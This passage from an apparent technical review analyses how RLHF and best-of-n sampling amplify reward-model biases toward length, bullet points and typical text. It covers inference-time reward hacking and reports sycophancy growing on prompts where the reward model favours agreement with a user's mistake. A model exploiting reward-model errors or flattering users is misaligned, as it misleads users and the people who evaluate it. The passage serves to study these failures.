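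Better reward models may not explain all of this difference. The highest figure, 0.17, comes from a 2023 reward model that strongly favored padded answers in another of the paper's tests. If even that model's correlation is this low, the newer test probably produces lower correlations in general, perhaps because a small language model wrote all of the answers. When Fein and colleagues pooled answers to different prompts, the average size of the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.32. Some of the newer reward models also penalize length, which can lower the score of a correct answer with a long explanation.

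Other stylistic preferences persist. All five reward models gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty, and all five tended to give higher scores to text that resembled the writing of the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers measured this resemblance by calculating how much more probable each answer was under that model than under nine others. Its correlations with reward ranged from 0.18 to 0.37. The analysis didn't hold quality fixed, so these answers may have scored higher because they were better. The researchers didn't test bold text or lists, so the paper doesn't show whether the preferences that Zhang and colleagues found have faded.

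A high benchmark score doesn't prove that a reward model ignores style. *UNMASK* (2026) searched the six parts of RewardBench 2 for surface features that predict which answer is labeled better. In the Focus part, most of the top features were signs of length or formatting in the losing answer, so a reward model could gain points by marking down long or heavily formatted answers without judging their content. In the part that tests whether answers follow precise instructions, the search found no such features.

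None of these studies tested the private reward models of the leading AI companies. Those models may be much better at judging quality, which should make them less likely to reward length by accident, especially on questions they can answer themselves. But better judgment wouldn't remove a preference that the raters really have.

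## Why a small reward gap produces a large change in behavior

Policy optimization can amplify a style even when the reward model matches the raters exactly, because the training objective turns a fixed difference in score between two responses into a factor that multiplies their relative probability. This factor grows exponentially with 1/β, where β is the weight of the KL penalty.

### The best policy for a given reward

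Consider a single prompt, and assume that training can assign any probability to each possible answer. Moving a little probability from answer B to answer A raises the expected reward in proportion to $r_A - r_B$. It also raises the penalty, in proportion to

$$\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(A)}-\ln\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(B)}\right].$$

At the optimum no such move is worth making in either direction, so the two amounts are equal for every pair of answers. The logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\text{base}}$ must therefore equal $r/\beta$ plus a constant, which gives

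$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. It cancels in any comparison of two answers:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(B)}\times e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}.$$

Now suppose the reward is a quality score plus δ for answers with bullet points, and that style and quality are independent, so that the base policy's bulleted and plain answers have the same spread of quality. Quality then contributes the same average factor to both groups and cancels too. What remains is

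$$\text{odds of bullets under } \pi^* = \text{odds of bullets under } \pi_{\text{base}}\times e^{\delta/\beta}.$$

If raters pick the bulleted version of equally good answers 55% of the time, the reward gap δ is 0.20. Suppose the base policy uses bullets in 20% of its answers, which is odds of 1 to 4. With a KL coefficient β of 1, training multiplies those odds by 1.22, so 23% of answers have bullets. At β = 0.1 the odds are multiplied by 7.4 and 65% of answers have bullets. At β = 0.05 they are multiplied by 55, and the share rises to 93%.

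*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.01, the ideal policy would omit the bullets about once in 100 million answers.

Raters prefer bullets by 0.2 in log-odds, and optimization shifts the policy toward bullets by 0.2/β. The shift equals the raters' preference only when β = 1. At β = 0.1, it is 2, ten times the raters' preference.

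The KL penalty does little to prevent this because the policy can use an already common style more often without moving far from the base policy. Raising the share of answers with bullets from 20% to 65% adds 0.09 to the average reward and moves the policy 0.48 nats, for a penalty of only 0.048 at β = 0.1. Using bullets in every answer would move it ln 5, or 1.6 nats, whereas always giving a correct proof that the base policy finds once in a thousand tries would move it 6.9 nats.

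The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so the figures above hold only if the scores are in Bradley-Terry log-odds. Developers often rescale rewards before training, so the training runs in two papers that both report β = 0.1 may differ greatly in how strongly they optimize the reward.

### Halving the gap or doubling the penalty

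The shift in style depends only on the ratio δ/β, so halving δ reduces it as much as doubling β. But β also divides every other difference in reward. Suppose that half of the base policy's answers are correct, that correctness is unrelated to whether an answer uses bullets, and that errors are hard to spot, so raters prefer the correct answer only 57% of the time. A correct answer then gets about 0.3 more reward than an incorrect one.

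| δ for bullets | β | Answers with bullets | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | | 20% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 23% | 57% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 65% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 93% | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 40% | 82% |

The last two rows have the same share of bullets, but accuracy is 13 points lower with the stronger penalty. The size of this drop depends on how strongly the reward favors quality. If correct answers earned 1.0 instead of 0.3, doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 would lower the share of correct answers from almost 100% to just 99.3%. A stronger penalty therefore most reduces the kinds of quality that raters can barely detect.

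### The covariance theorem

Real answers rarely have style and quality neatly separated. Shapira and colleagues prove a result that doesn't need the separation. Rewritten with β as the penalty weight (theirs is the inverse), their theorem says that for any bounded property *g* of an answer,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\big(g,\;e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

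Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. The proof is short. The optimal policy's average of *g* is an average over the base policy's answers in which each answer has weight $e^{r/\beta}$. Subtracting the unweighted average leaves the covariance between *g* and the weight, divided by the average weight. (A parallel theorem covers best-of-*n* sampling.)

For a yes-or-no feature that the base policy shows with probability *p*, the change becomes

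$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[e^{r/\beta}]},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of answers with and without the feature. When optimization is weak, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1+r/\beta$, and the theorem reduces to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g]\approx\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}(g,r)}{\beta}.$$

For bullets, this approximation is *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference in average reward, divided by β. In the earlier example, it predicts a rise of 3.2 percentage points at β = 1, close to the exact figure of 3.4. At β = 0.1, it predicts 32 points, but the exact figure is 45, so the approximation becomes inaccurate at the settings developers use.

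The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the base policy shows the feature half the time and zero when it shows it always or never. Reweighting can't produce a style the base policy never uses. Shapira and colleagues make a similar point about sycophancy: if the base policy gives the same factual answer almost every time, whatever the user believes, there is almost no variation to amplify. But a rare feature can grow more than the factor suggests. If bullets appear in 1% of answers, δ = 0.2 raises them to 7% at β = 0.1 and to 36% at β = 0.05.

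When style and quality are related, even the direction of the change can depend on β. In a case modeled on one in the paper's appendix, every bulleted answer scores 1, while nine in ten plain answers score 0 and the rest score 5. Bulleted answers have the higher average reward (1 against 0.5), so weak optimization makes them more common. But at β = 1, the average weight is 2.7 for bulleted answers and 15.7 for plain ones, so the policy produces fewer bulleted answers and more of the plain answers that score 5.

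### From win rates to the reward gap

A 55% win rate gives δ = 0.20 only if the two answers in each pair are equally good. Suppose instead that one answer is better by 2 points of reward, and that the better one is equally likely to be the bulleted or the plain one. Quality now decides most comparisons, since a 2-point advantage wins 88% of the time, and a preference for bullets can change the result only in the remaining close calls. To bring the overall win rate to 55%, δ has to be about 0.47:

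$$\tfrac12\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.47+2)}}+\frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.47-2)}}\right]\approx\tfrac12\,(0.922+0.178)=0.55.$$

A reward model that can't distinguish answers by quality would fit a gap of δ = 0.20 to these labels, which makes 65% of answers bulleted at β = 0.1. A model that measures quality perfectly would recover the raters' actual gap of 0.47, which raises that share to 96%.

If the style tends to accompany better answers, the 55% win rate instead overstates δ, because some of it reflects quality. Raw win rates for length in public datasets may contain both errors, so they give neither an upper nor a lower limit on δ.

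Shapira and colleagues' condition for when labels produce a reward gap avoids the problem by taking log-odds before averaging. For each possible pair of one answer with the feature and one without it, they compute the log-odds that raters choose the one with the feature, then average over the pairs. In the example above, half of the pairs have log-odds of 2.47 and half have −1.53, so the average is the correct 0.47. If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, this average equals the difference in mean reward between the two groups. Weak optimization then makes the feature more common exactly when the average is positive.

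A style can win most comparisons and still become rarer under very weak optimization. Suppose nine in ten bulleted answers score 0.5 above every plain answer, while the tenth is garbled and scores 6 below. Bulleted answers win 56% of mixed comparisons, but their mean reward is 0.15 lower, so very weak optimization would make them slightly less common. Under strong optimization, at β = 0.1, the garbled answers practically vanish, the good bulleted ones multiply, and the share of bulleted answers rises from 20% to 97%. The label condition predicts the direction of change only when optimization is weak.

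Real preferences may not fit any set of scores, for instance if raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The appendix constructs four answers for which the average log-odds favor the feature by 0.32, but the best-fitting rewards disfavor it by 0.07. Shapira and colleagues prove a bound that rules out such reversals when the reward model is accurate enough. If the raters' and the reward model's win rates on mixed pairs all lie between κ and 1 − κ, and the model's predictions are off by ε on average, the mean reward gap is at least the average log-odds minus ε/[κ(1 − κ)]. With win rates between 20% and 80% and average log-odds of 0.2, the bound guarantees a positive gap only if the average error is below about 3 percentage points, which is a strict requirement for the reward models described earlier. Checking it would also take many raters per pair, because a win rate can't be measured from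 a single label.

### How far length moves

Length isn't a yes-or-no feature, but we can make a simple estimate if length and reward follow bell curves among the base policy's answers to a prompt. Let σ be the standard deviation of reward and ρ the correlation between reward and length.

Multiplying the bell curve for reward by $e^{r/\beta}$ gives another bell curve of the same width, whose mean is higher by σ²/β, or σ/β standard deviations. Two such curves that lie *t* standard deviations apart have a KL divergence of *t*²/2. The reweighting depends on an answer only through its reward, so this is also the divergence between the two policies, and *t* = √(2KL). Length rises by ρ standard deviations for each standard deviation of reward, so

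$$\text{shift in mean length}=\rho\,\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}\ \text{ standard deviations}.$$

With ρ = 0.3 and KL = 10 nats, the shift is 0.3 × √20, or about 1.3 standard deviations. If the base policy's answers average 150 words with a standard deviation of 60, the new average is about 230 words.

Shapira and colleagues prove in an appendix that, as 1/β increases, the average of any property changes at a rate equal to its covariance with reward under the current policy. This explains why length and bullets behave differently. With a bell-curve distribution, the covariance stays constant, so average length keeps growing steadily. For bullets, it shrinks toward zero as nearly every answer comes to include them, so their frequency levels off.

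In the formula, the size of the length bonus determines the shift at a fixed β, but only the correlation ρ between length and reward determines it at a fixed KL. If a reward model scored only length (ρ = 1), a policy trained on it to a KL of 10 nats would lengthen its answers by 4.5 standard deviations, however small the bonus. If the scores also depended on quality and the length bonus stayed the same, length would account for less of the variation in scores, and the shift at 10 nats would be smaller.

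Even a small correlation between a stylistic feature and reward can change a policy's behavior substantially. If reward has a standard deviation of 1 and bullets appear in 20% of answers, a reward gap of 0.2 in their favor corresponds to a correlation of only 0.08. Yet a policy that has moved 10 nats from its starting point would use bullets in about 38% of answers, nearly double the original share. Length can be treated the same way. Fein and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.10 between length and score in the newer reward models they tested, which would lengthen answers by about 0.45 standard deviations at the same distance. The correlation of 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found on WebGPT would lengthen them by 3.2 standard deviations.

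The larger figure is only a rough estimate. Answers 3.2 standard deviations longer than average are rare under the base policy, so the reward model was trained on few of them, and its scores may stop rising with length or rise faster. Bell curves also leave out extreme errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty doesn't protect against heavy-tailed errors in the reward, where a few answers get enormous undeserved scores. A policy can greatly raise its average reward by making such answers slightly more likely, which barely increases the KL divergence.

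### Preference collapse

The same mathematics appears in research on why trained models lose variety. Slocum and colleagues consider two possible answers, one of which a share *p* of raters prefer. The optimal policy gives that answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}.$$

Since $e^{\delta}=p/(1-p)$, the δ/β rule can also be written in terms of p, the share of raters who prefer an answer. At β = 0.1, the policy multiplies the base policy's odds by the raters' odds to the tenth power. If 80% of raters prefer one answer (odds of 4 to 1) and the base policy gives both equally often, the new odds are $4^{10}$, about a million to one, and the policy gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

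With more than two answers, *p* is the share of people who like an answer best. In the paper's hypothetical survey on how to reduce income inequality, 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, and the other three options get 20%, 15% and 10%. If the model initially chose each option equally often, the ideal policy at β = 0.1 would choose a higher minimum wage more than 99.99% of the time.

Slocum and colleagues also argue that if people barely care which of two synonyms a sentence uses, the optimal policy will still pick one nearly every time. Whether it does depends on β and on how strong the preference is. If people are split exactly 50–50, the policy keeps the base policy's mix. If they prefer one word 52% to 48%, an even mix becomes 69% to 31% at β = 0.1, and the other word almost disappears only when β is around 0.01.

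In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) first consider training without a KL penalty. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and the reward model reflects this accurately, the policy that maximizes reward gives that answer every time. They also show that with a KL penalty, the policy matches the split among raters only if the penalty's weight, β, is 1 and the base policy gives all answers equal probability, which no real language model does.

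They call the loss of minority preferences *preference collapse*, but the collapse they prove under a KL penalty comes from the base policy. Suppose raters prefer A to B by 60 to 40, while the base policy gives B nine times as often as A. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives A only 14% of the time. If the base policy never gives A, the optimal policy never will either, whatever the reward. A style bias that grows because β is small is a different problem, and it can move the policy away from what the base policy usually does.

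To show that collapse happens in practice, Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The base policy usually gave nearly all of a pair's combined probability to one answer, while the reward model's preferences were more even. The researchers suggest that length may be responsible. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities (a token is a word or word fragment), so a long answer is almost always less probable than a short one. For the same reason, the result is little evidence about style. Any particular long answer is improbable even under a policy that always writes at length, because there are so many possible long answers.

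Both papers attribute the effect to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes it to the goal of maximizing expected reward, which the KL penalty counteracts. For style, the formula supports the second explanation, because a heavier penalty always brings the policy closer to the base policy. But critics of the penalty are right that it preserves the base policy's habits rather than the proportion of raters who prefer each style. If the base policy uses bullets in 5% of answers and half of users would like them, a strong penalty keeps the share near 5%.

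Sharpening can make a policy better than its labels. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that when raters disagree because of random error, raising their shares to a high power works like a majority vote. If 60% of raters spot the correct answer, a policy that gives it 98% of the time is better than one that copies the raters. But the exponent also exaggerates the raters' biases, such as a preference for bullet points, in the same way.

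### Typicality bias

Raters may also have a general preference for familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this *typicality bias* and use it to explain why a chatbot asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same one each time. They measure how typical an answer is by its log-probability under a base model, which learned from enormous amounts of ordinary text, and write the reward as

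$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\ln\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x),$$

where α is the strength of the bias and ε(*x*) is a term that depends only on the prompt and so cancels. Substituting this into the optimal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Under typicality bias, the trained policy's probabilities for equally good answers are proportional to the base policy's probabilities raised to a power greater than one. If the base policy gives two such answers probabilities of 80% and 20%, and α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the trained policy gives them 94% and 6%. Typicality bias therefore makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer, whereas a fixed bonus for bullets makes bullets more common even if they were rare to begin with.

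To estimate α, the researchers used 6,874 pairs of answers with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate answers on several qualities. The more typical answer in a pair, meaning the one with the higher per-token probability under the base model, tended to be rated more helpful. The estimates of α were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer more typical by one standard deviation had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful.

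The estimate of 0.57 is based on the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer, so the estimate must be converted before it is used in the exponent. For answers of 200 tokens, the matching value of α is about 0.003, which gives an exponent of about 1.03 at β = 0.1. Using 0.57 directly would incorrectly give an exponent of 6.7.

A small bias can still have a large effect because the total log-probabilities of two long answers may differ by tens of nats. Preference odds of 1.42 in favor of the more typical answer correspond to a reward gap of 0.35. At β = 0.1, that gap multiplies the policy's odds of producing the more typical answer over the other by about 33.

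This may not all be bias. Two answers with the same correctness rating can differ in clarity or completeness, and clear writing may also be more predictable. *Verbalized Sampling* also reports a separate test, with no control for quality, in which five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs across four preference datasets.

### When no amplification follows

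If a style earns no extra reward, its odds don't change on average, no matter how small β is. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) emphasize that when two answers earn the same reward, such as two correct solutions to an automatically checked math problem, training preserves their ratio under the base policy. A correct solution in an unusual style therefore stays as rare, relative to one in the usual style, as it was before training.

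A real preference for a style can also have no net effect. If raters' preference for bullets adds 0.2 to the reward, but the content of the base policy's bulleted answers is consistently worse by the same amount, the two effects cancel. Once the policy learns to write better bulleted answers, they can earn a higher reward than unbulleted ones because the 0.2 remains.

A policy can also adopt a style without exaggerating the raters' preference for it. From a base rate of 50%, optimization at β = 1 with δ = 0.2 produces bullets in 55% of answers, which matches how often raters chose the bulleted answer. At larger values of β, the policy favors bullets less than the raters did.

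### How real training differs from the ideal

All of these results describe a policy at the exact optimum, but real policies usually stop well short of it. In the bell-curve model with a reward standard deviation of 1, the optimum has a KL divergence from the base policy of 50 nats at β = 0.1 and 5,000 nats at β = 0.01. A policy trained with β = 0.1 that stops at 10 nats is only as far from the base policy as the optimum for β = 0.22. If it followed the ideal path to that point, it would use bullets in 38% of answers, compared with 65% at the optimum for β = 0.1. The KL divergence a policy has reached is therefore a better guide to its likely style than the β used to train it.

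Stopping training early reduces the drift toward a favored style but doesn't change its direction. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* finds that, under idealized learning dynamics, the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly, so the odds of a favored style would grow exponentially as training continues. Xiao and colleagues argue that early stopping reduces the bias but can't remove it, because the training target is itself biased.

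Real training can also change behavior more than the formula predicts. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so learning to write lists for recipes may lead it to write lists in reply to condolence messages, where the reward for lists is zero or negative. The gap δ may also grow or change sign as the policy drifts toward unusual text. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that limited data, limited model capacity and overoptimization could alter the effects they predict.

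The evidence on variety in finished models is mixed. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites one study in which PPO reduced the variety of summaries but made no meaningful difference to the variety of answers to general instructions. In another study it cites, some models lost the most variety during supervised fine-tuning and others during DPO. A uniform style in a finished chatbot may therefore have developed before any optimization against a reward.

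## What best-of-n sampling selects for

Training only approximates the ideal policy, but we can calculate the effect of best-of-*n* sampling exactly. The language model doesn't change, so any shift in style comes from keeping whichever of the *n* answers the reward model scores highest.

### Two worked cases

Suppose 20% of the base policy's answers have bullet points, and the reward model scores every bulleted answer above every plain one. With 16 samples, the user gets a plain answer only if all 16 are plain, which happens with probability $0.8^{16}$, or about 3%. So about 97% of the answers users see have bullets.

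As with pairs, even a tiny reward advantage δ for bullets decides the outcome if the answers are otherwise equally good. Bullets matter much less if the answers differ in quality. When quality scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and δ is 0.2, best-of-16 raises the share of bulleted answers from 20% to only 26%.

This example assumes that answer length and reward both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.3. Best-of-16 sampling selects the answer with the highest reward, which is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean reward. The selected answer is therefore longer than the mean by an average of 0.3 × 1.77, or 0.53 standard deviations. If the base policy's answers average 150 words with a standard deviation of 60, the selected answers average 182 words.

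| Samples (*n*) | Bulleted, if bullets decide the score | Bulleted, if δ = 0.2 and quality varies | Average length at ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 150 words |
| 4 | 59% | 23% | 169 words |
| 16 | 97% | 26% | 182 words |
| 64 | Over 99.9% | 28% | 192 words |
| 256 | Over 99.9% | 30% | 201 words |

Best-of-n sampling compares only answers to the same prompt, so its effect on length depends on how strongly reward and length correlate within prompts. Fein and colleagues found an average within-prompt correlation of 0.10 for newer reward models, at which best-of-16 would lengthen answers by 0.18 standard deviations. Singhal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 on WebGPT, which would raise that to 1.27 standard deviations. Fein and colleagues also report overall rank correlations of 0.27 and 0.37 in two other tests, but these may partly reflect differences between prompts.

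### The exact formula

Shapira and colleagues prove a general result that doesn't need bell curves. Let $U(y)$ be the probability that a fresh answer from the base policy scores no higher than answer *y*. If *y* is one of the *n* samples, it wins when the other *n* − 1 all score no higher, which has probability $U(y)^{n-1}$. Any of the *n* samples could be the winner, so if there are no ties,

$$\pi_n(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\times n\,U(y)^{n-1}.$$

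For any bounded property *g* of an answer, the change in its average is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_n}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g]=n\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\big(g,\;U^{\,n-1}\big).$$

Best-of-*n* sampling reweights answers in the same way as KL-penalized training, but with $nU^{n-1}$ in place of the exponential weight. At *n* = 16, the highest-scoring answers become 16 times as likely, and an answer at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely. An answer with the median score becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Only answers above the 83rd percentile become more likely, so a style becomes more common if it is overrepresented among roughly the top sixth of scores.

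Best-of-*n* depends only on how the answers are ranked, so rescaling the rewards has no effect, unlike in KL-penalized training. The effect of δ depends on its size relative to the spread of scores among answers to the same prompt. A reward model with a small, constant preference for bullets will therefore change style most on prompts where the base policy's answers are about equally good, such as easy factual questions.

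Selection can also make a feature rarer. In a test on sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues split prompts by whether the reward model scored answers that agreed with the user's mistake higher, on average, than answers that corrected it. As *n* grew, agreement became more common on prompts where it scored higher and less common on prompts where correction did.

### Distance from the base policy

Researchers often state the KL divergence of best-of-*n* from the base policy as

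$$\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is 1.8 nats at *n* = 16 and 4.5 nats at *n* = 256. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this is an upper bound and not the exact value. In their simplest counterexample, a model has only two possible answers, each with probability one half. Always giving the better one is a divergence of ln 2, about 0.69 nats, so the true value never exceeds that, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when the base policy is unlikely to produce the same answer twice in *n* tries, which is usual for long answers.

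A change in style can move the policy less than the formula suggests. If bullets were the only thing that affected the score, and the procedure broke ties at random, going from 20% to 97% bulleted answers would move the policy 1.44 nats rather than the 1.8 the formula gives.

The bound allows a rough comparison with KL-penalized training. Under the bell-curve assumptions, best-of-16 raises the average reward by 1.77 standard deviations. The ideal KL-penalized policy could achieve the same increase at a divergence of 1.56 nats, so best-of-*n* is almost as efficient. But best-of-*n* would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach 10 nats, the divergence used in the earlier training examples.

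### Measured changes in formatting and length

Zhang and colleagues tested best-of-*n* with four of the reward models from their planted-bias experiment. One was trained without planted pairs, and the other three were trained with pairs favoring bold text, lists or both. The base policy was the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and the prompts came from AlpacaEval and UltraFeedback.

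Bold text and lists both became more frequent as *n* grew, under all four reward models. Under the reward model trained to favor both, the share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. The odds increased by a factor of about 1.4 in each case. In the bell-curve model, a reward gap of 0.2 standard deviations has the same effect at *n* = 16. If formatting alone had decided the score, four samples would have been enough to put bold text in 89% of answers.

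The reward model with no planted pairs had shown almost no preference for lists as such, but best-of-*n* still made lists more common, presumably because answers with lists tended to have something else that the model rewarded, such as more detail. Some of the increase under the other reward models probably has the same cause, and some of it may reflect better answers. The planted pairs typically made the increase larger, and that extra increase is easier to attribute to a preference for formatting.

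Direct measurements of length at different values of *n* are harder to find. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) probably comes closest. It compares an ordinary reward model with one trained to ignore features unrelated to the prompt, such as length and format. When the two models selected answers from 8 and from 64 samples, the ordinary model chose longer ones. This shows that the choice of reward model affects length under best-of-*n*, but it is weaker evidence of how quickly length grows with *n*.

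### Limits on how far style can move

Best-of-*n* only returns answers that the base policy wrote. If a feature appears in a share *p* of the base policy's answers, its share after selection can't exceed $1-(1-p)^n$, the chance that at least one of the *n* samples has it. A feature found in one answer in a thousand can therefore appear in at most 1.6% of best-of-16 outputs, however highly the reward model scores it. Average length has a similar ceiling. In the 150-word example, a reward model that scored only length would raise the best-of-16 average to 256 words.

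Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that the barrier to finding rare styles with best-of-*n* is practical, not absolute. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, so enough samples would eventually produce any style. Changing the model's parameters can make a rare behavior common across prompts, whereas best-of-*n* has to find it again each time.

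Best-of-*n* would need about $10^{23}$ samples per prompt to match the 65% of bulleted answers that KL-penalized training ideally reaches at δ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, if quality scores have a standard deviation of 1. At realistic values of *n*, it amplifies a small stylistic preference much less than KL-penalized training with a small β would, except on prompts where the samples hardly differ in quality.

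This protection disappears if developers train the model on the selected answers, as Beirami and colleagues note Meta did with Llama 2. The selected style then becomes part of the base policy for the next round of selection. If a feature starts in 1% of answers and always decides the score, it appears in 15% of the selected answers after one round of best-of-16. If the retrained model reproduces that share, a second round raises it to 92%.

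### When more samples reduce quality

Best-of-*n* can also lead to overoptimization, where true quality falls as *n* grows. This happens because the highest-scoring of many answers is often one that the reward model overrates. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines the *hacking threshold* as the value of *n* at which true quality starts to fall. The paper proves that average true quality can change direction at most once as *n* grows, so it may keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. An imperfect reward model doesn't guarantee a decline. For example, if it overrates every answer by the same amount, the ranking is still correct and more samples can only help.

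Let $q(u)$ be the average true quality of answers at percentile *u* of the reward model's scores. The threshold is the value of *n* that satisfies

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0.$$

The left side is the rate at which average true quality changes with *n*. The factor $1+n\ln u$ is positive only near the top of the range. At *n* = 16, a slight increase in *n* moves probability from the bottom 94% of scores to the top 6%. This improves quality only if the answers gaining probability are better, on average, than those losing it. As *n* grows, the outcome depends on a smaller and smaller group of top-scoring answers, and a reward model's mistakes within that group matter more than its accuracy elsewhere.

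To demonstrate this, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt and made the score match true quality except in the highest-scoring 5%, where higher scores meant lower quality. They then compared ordinary best-of-*n* with a softer version, which picks among the samples at random but favors high scores. From about *n* = 50, the softer version at its best setting gave 10% higher true reward. An advantage at this sample size makes sense because 50 samples have a 92% chance of including at least one response from the faulty 5%, compared with 56% for 16 samples.

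They also trained small reward models on labels from a larger one, which stood in for true quality, and in some runs flipped 25% of the labels. In some cases true quality rose and then fell. In others the small reward model was so misleading that it was best to use the base policy without selection. Finding the threshold requires some measurements of true quality, for instance from a stronger and more expensive judge. If that judge overrates long answers as the reward model does, the calculated threshold will be too high.

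How well best-of-*n* performs also depends on how quality is measured. Earlier theoretical work criticized it for its effect on expected true reward. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that win rate is closer to how developers train and evaluate reward models, and they prove that previously proposed alternatives to best-of-*n* are suboptimal by that measure. But if the people judging the comparisons like bullet points for their own sake, win rate counts an increase in bullets as an improvement.

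### Competing tails

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) examines why a reward model that is right on average can still fail at large *n*. For problems with checkable answers, it treats the scores of correct and incorrect answers as two separate distributions. Best-of-*n* succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. This depends mostly on the distributions' averages when *n* is small and on their spreads when *n* is large, because the wider distribution produces more extreme scores.

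Suppose that both are bell curves, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$ for correct and wrong answers. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

$$n^\star=\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

The result is very sensitive to the difference in spread. If correct answers score 1 point higher on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.2, the crossover comes at about 270,000 samples. Raising the wrong answers' standard deviation to 1.3 lowers the crossover to about 260 samples.

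Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model, using several highly ranked reward models. Correct answers had higher average scores, but incorrect ones often had more variable scores, a pattern that makes accuracy decline when the best answer is chosen from many samples. Benchmarks that count how often a reward model prefers the correct answer in a pair would miss this, because that count determines whether two samples are better than one but not what happens with hundreds.

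The researchers also propose a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. After at least 32 samples, it fits two bell curves to the scores, uses the one with the higher mean to represent the correct answers, and stops once *n* passes the estimated crossover. The rule was more accurate than ordinary best-of-*n* and used fewer samples on problems where accuracy eventually fell, but it did not improve accuracy on problems where accuracy kept rising.

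The experiments concern correctness, but the argument also applies to style. If the scores of bulleted answers vary more than those of plain ones, bullets can become rarer at small *n* and then appear in most selected answers at large *n*, even if they lower the average score.

### Pessimistic selection

Another approach is to lower the scores of unusual answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers from the base policy. A large prediction error suggests that an answer is unlike those the reward model scores reliably. The method subtracts a penalty proportional to this error from each answer's score, then picks the answer with the highest adjusted score.

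They tested it with a 3-billion-parameter language model on three sets of reasoning problems. They had trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Each cell in the table gives the highest accuracy at any *n*, then the accuracy at *n* = 512.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
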